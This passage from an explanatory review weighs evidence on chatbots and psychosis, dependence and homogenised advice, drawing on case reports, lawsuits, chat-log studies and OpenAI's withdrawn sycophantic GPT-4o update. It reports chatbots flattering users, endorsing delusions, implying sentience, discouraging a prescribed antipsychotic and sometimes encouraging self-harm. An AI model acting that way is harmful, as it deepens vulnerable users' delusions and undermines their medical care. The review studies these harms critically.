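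This sameness is the best candidate for a harm that separate human advisers could hardly produce, because it comes from the similarity of the advice across teams rather than the quality of any one person's advice. AI isn't the only possible cause, since a single influential textbook might send all twenty teams the same way, but the teams would at least know they were using the same book. With an assistant, each team has a private conversation about its own project and may think the recommendation is tailored to it.

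Experiments provide good evidence that assistants make ideas and writing more alike, but there is no good evidence that this has left any large group knowing less or solving fewer problems. Researchers could test part of this by giving groups a problem with many possible solutions and randomly assigning them to consult one assistant, one human expert, several different experts or nobody. If groups with one expert failed as often as groups with the assistant, the harm would come from sharing an adviser and not from AI. Researchers would still need field data to learn how often people follow the same suggestion in ordinary life, where they can also ask friends, ignore the assistant or ask it for a less obvious idea.

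## Delusions and dependence in chat logs and case reports

Averages across many users can hide rare but severe harm. Doctors, journalists and lawyers have described people whose false or grandiose beliefs grew over long conversations with a chatbot. News reports often call this "AI psychosis", although *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* points out that this is not a formal diagnosis. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, mainly through hallucinations or delusions, and a delusion is a belief that contrary evidence doesn't change.

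### A week of messages after magic mushrooms

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. At a recreational event he took about 10 grams of dried magic mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He then slept about five hours in six nights and talked at length to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. Shah and Morrin had access to a transcript of their patient's conversation.

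He asked how magic mushrooms could "unleash" his potential, and ChatGPT stressed the benefits but mentioned the risks only briefly. As his ideas became more grandiose, it gave some sensible advice, such as to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, but it mostly encouraged him. When he asked whether he had "completed life", it told him he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment".

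His partner and a friend took him to an emergency department. When he asked ChatGPT what mania was, it replied that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was checking in and wanted care. It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed, and he refused it, citing a chatbot's advice. The doctors detained him under mental health law. On the ward he agreed to take olanzapine, and staff wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. Over two weeks his sleep returned to normal and his grandiose ideas faded.

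The transcript shows what ChatGPT wrote, but not whether it made him more ill. Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause. The ban on ChatGPT started at about the same time as the medication and the hospital routine, so his recovery doesn't show that the ban helped. His refusal of olanzapine is the clearest sign of the chatbot's influence, but he refused it again at a private clinic after weeks of restricted chatbot use, so he might have refused it the first time without the chatbot.

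He later recalled that the conversation was "never-ending because the computer can always reply" and that he had begun to ignore his family, friends and doctors. A friend who believed the mushrooms had enlightened him could have told him the same things, but could not have kept replying without a break.

### Cases with other explanations

*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no drug use and no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis, then for personal matters. Over eight weeks he became manic. He believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and could protect Europe from the American tariffs of April 2025 by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT consistently supported these beliefs, and he contacted several politicians about them.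 Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

Østergaard suggested in 2023 that generative AI might strengthen delusions in vulnerable people. Augustin (2025) notes this in *KI-assoziierte Psychose* ("AI-Associated Psychosis") and takes the new case as evidence that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. The case is better evidence than the British one because no drugs were involved. However, mania often begins in early adulthood without any chatbot use, and people who are becoming manic tend to sleep less and talk more, so the patient's heavy chatbot use may have been partly a symptom.

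Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman with no previous psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother. López González reports in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that a chatbot told her "You're not crazy". Pierre and colleagues say it is unclear how often such cases are new illnesses rather than existing ones getting worse.

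*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who thought online media were sending him coded messages before he started spending most evenings with a chatbot. Those evenings may have prolonged his illness, but they can't have started it. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot suggested, over thousands of messages, that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and periods of confusion, so her doctors investigated physical causes.

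Lawsuits add more cases, but their claims are less certain. In July 2026 a Californian man with bipolar disorder sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). OpenAI said its models encourage users to seek real-world help (Dunya News, *California man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT worsened his mental illness*, 2026). The complaint gives only the man's side, and bipolar disorder can cause delusions without a chatbot. That October, eight state attorneys general and five groups of private plaintiffs brought further complaints against the company, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Trials could reveal complete chat logs and internal company records, which doctors rarely see.

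### The update OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI finished releasing the flattering update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday the company had decided that the model was behaving badly and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says the update validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

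Besides the training signal based on users' ratings, the update included new uses of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the flattery. The company had no specific test for sycophancy before release. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the users who tried it seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it.

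This is good evidence that a developer can make an assistant more flattering by accident, and that users' approval is a poor way to detect the problem. The update explains few of the reported delusions, though, because it was available for only a few days, and people had long conversations with other versions of GPT-4o for months before and after it.

OpenAI has since estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. Shah and Morrin caution that this figure comes from automated analysis and has not been peer-reviewed. In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, outside researchers had clinicians rate replies from three versions of ChatGPT to messages with and without psychotic content. The clinicians did not know which version wrote each reply. All three versions often replied inappropriately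 to the psychotic messages, though GPT-5 did better than the free version that most people used, according to JAMA Network.

### Logs from 19 people who reported harm

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically, many of whom came from a support group. The researchers devised 28 labels, such as "endorses a delusion", and used a Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, to apply them to every message. They checked 560 of the model's decisions, and 78% matched the majority judgment of human raters.

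The users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots implied they were sentient in 21% of theirs and attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation tended to be more than twice as long. One participant began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character. Another died by suicide. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred them to help in 56% of cases, but encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%.

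Moore and colleagues had no logs from heavy users who stayed well. Chatbots may be just as sycophantic with those users, in which case sycophancy alone can't explain who becomes deluded. The study found sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages, but it defined the term broadly. The definition included summarising what the user had just said, which chatbots did in 36% of their messages and which therapists also do with their patients.

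*The Dynamics of Delusion*, by an overlapping team, used the same 19 people's logs to investigate whether the chatbots influenced their users or merely echoed them. The team used earlier messages to predict whether each new one would endorse a delusion, and the predictions were much better when they allowed for the chatbot's influence on the user. Users affected the chatbot strongly but briefly, while its effect on them was weaker but lasted longer. The strongest influence overall was the chatbot's effect on itself. On average, its earlier messages roughly tripled the odds that it would endorse a delusion and raised the user's odds by nearly half.

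These figures fit the feedback between user and chatbot in the mathematical models of delusional spirals, but the order of messages can't prove that one caused another. Someone who is becoming manic may write more delusional messages every day, however the chatbot replies. The labelling may also have exaggerated the link, because the model that labelled each message was also given the three before it. A delusional reply from the chatbot could have made the user's next message seem more delusional than it was. An experiment that tried to produce delusions would settle the matter, but it would be unethical.

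### Handing judgement to Claude

Studies that recruit people because they were harmed can't show how common the harm is. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead sampled 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. One Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the rest on a four-point scale from "none" to "severe". Confirming a user's delusion about a government plot, for example, counted as severe.

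| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values, such as later regret | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | Below 1% |

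Claude most often validated false beliefs that users already held, and rarely invented them. Most of these users were looking for validation. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, then regretted it because the words didn't feel like their own.

These rates are rough estimates. The model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-point scale a random guess could do that more than half the time. Errors also matter more when severe cases are rare. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, these errors would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%. The rates could also be too low, because the researchers saw each conversation in isolation and would have missed any harm that appeared later.

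Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Approval rates were also above average where users had adopted false beliefs, but far below average where they had acted on Claude's advice in ways they seemed to regret. Someone who has accepted a false belief usually has no reason to complain, unlike someone who has noticed a bad outcome.

Sharma and colleagues also found people who depended on Claude for almost every decision, even whether to shower or eat first. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependence, the users' other sources of support had collapsed. Some users called Claude "Master" or "guru". Human gurus have had equally submissive followers, and some anxious adults ring a parent before every decision. The study can't show whether Claude made people dependent or attracted people who already were.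 It also didn't compare Claude with humans, which researchers could do by applying the same ratings to conversations on a telephone helpline or an online forum.

### Shared delusions, online groups and television

In 1877 the French psychiatrists Charles Lasègue and Jules Falret described *folie à deux*, in which one person passes a delusion to another, usually a close relative and often someone with less authority in the relationship. Several psychiatrists have compared delusions involving chatbots to this disorder, but the roles don't quite match. The user usually introduces the delusion and the chatbot agrees, as the weaker partner would, but the user may then treat its agreement as confirmation from an expert. The British patient, for instance, had come to trust AI after years of finding it reliable at work.

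*Folie à deux* is rare, partly because few people have a companion who will accept their delusions. Almost anyone can use a chatbot at any hour, and its replies may affirm their delusions. The difference is one of degree, but it could be large. Doctors have traditionally treated the shared disorder by separating the two people, much as the hospital separated the British patient from ChatGPT.

Online groups can also confirm delusions at any hour. In *'Mind Control' Experiences on the Internet* (2006), Vaughan Bell and colleagues studied online accounts by people who believed that others were controlling their minds with technology. Psychiatrists judged the accounts delusional, and the websites linked to one another in what looked like a real community. Members of such a group can share the work of encouraging a newcomer, which a chatbot does alone. But the newcomer has to fit the group's existing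 story, whereas a chatbot will develop whatever story the user brings.

Television and radio have mainly supplied the themes of delusions. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Victor Tausk described patients who believed a machine was influencing them from a distance. Joel and Ian Gold's *The "Truman Show" Delusion* (2012) describes people who thought their lives were a secretly filmed television programme. A chatbot, unlike a television, can reply when someone asks whether such a belief is true, although a sympathetic friend can too.

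### Cause, amplifier or subject

A chatbot might cause a psychosis that would never otherwise have happened, hasten or worsen one, or only supply the subject of the delusions. The best evidence on how often each occurs comes from *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, for which researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee searched patients' records for words such as "ChatGPT". They identified 28 cases of psychosis linked to chatbot use among 215,712 people who had received mental health care since December 2022, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026).

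The researchers judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases (64%). In another six (21%), it was the subject of the delusion. That leaves at most four cases in which it could have set off new symptoms. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it, so AI, like television before it, can supply the content of a delusion without any conversation.

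Of the patients whose psychosis was linked to chatbot use, 61% were in their first episode, compared with 29% of those who only had delusions about AI. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, thinks people in the early stages of psychosis are vulnerable because they are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. But first-episode patients tend to be young, and young people use chatbots more, which might explain part of the difference.

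The researchers also noted that 24 of the 28 cases appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. But that period covers more than half of the time they studied, so about 16 cases would be expected in it at a steady rate. Chatbot use also grew quickly. The timing is therefore only weak evidence against GPT-4o in particular.

Psychiatrists disagree about how to interpret this evidence. Østergaard thinks chatbots can lead to severe delusions in people with no history of mental illness. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that he had expected a wave of patients after reading the news, but what doctors were seeing in clinics and emergency departments seemed "very different". *Machine madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) points out that delusions often reflect the concerns of the wider society, which would make AI an obvious subject. *Artificial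 intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) takes a middle position, proposing that a user's existing vulnerability combines with the chatbot's flattery and false statements.

The middle position fits most of the cases best. If it is right, chatbots are still harmful, because a psychosis that comes sooner or lasts longer can lead to the loss of a job or a marriage. It is harder to say whether a less agreeable chatbot would have prevented the harm. Contradicting someone's delusions often doesn't work, as *The Dynamics of Delusion* notes, and families often find this out.

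### Why the cases can't give a rate

A detailed case report can show that a chatbot endorsed a delusion or advised a patient against medication, so harm is possible. It can't show how common the harm is, because doctors publish unusual cases and nobody publishes the uneventful conversations. It also can't show how many of the same people would have become ill without chatbots.

Many chatbot users would develop psychosis even if they had never used a chatbot. Suppose that 25 people in every 100,000 develop psychosis for the first time each year, which is close to international estimates. If ChatGPT had 800 million users and no effect on mental health, about 200,000 of them would still develop psychosis each year. Some would have spent the preceding weeks in long conversations with it, and their logs could look much like the ones doctors have published.

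OpenAI's 0.07% has the same problem. About one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, so some users would show signs of psychosis in any given week even if ChatGPT had no effect. Vanderbilt's figure of about one patient in 7,700 probably undercounts affected patients, because the researchers could find a case only if a clinician had asked about AI and recorded the answer, and Sheffield is still urging psychiatrists to start asking. The figure also covers only people already receiving mental health care at one centre, so it doesn't give a rate for chatbot users in general.

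The lack of a surge in patients is evidence against a very large effect, but not against a moderate one. At the assumed rate, a city of a million people would have about 250 new cases of psychosis a year. If chatbots caused 10% more, there would be 275. Chance alone often changes the yearly total by 15 or 20, so no single clinic would notice the increase.

In a better study, researchers would ask people with a first episode of psychosis about their chatbot use before they became ill, and ask similar people who stayed well about theirs. They should also ask both groups how much time they spent with online communities and with friends who shared their beliefs. Chat logs would be more reliable than memory for checking whether heavy use came before the first symptoms. Moore and colleagues want AI companies to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline conversations with independent researchers.
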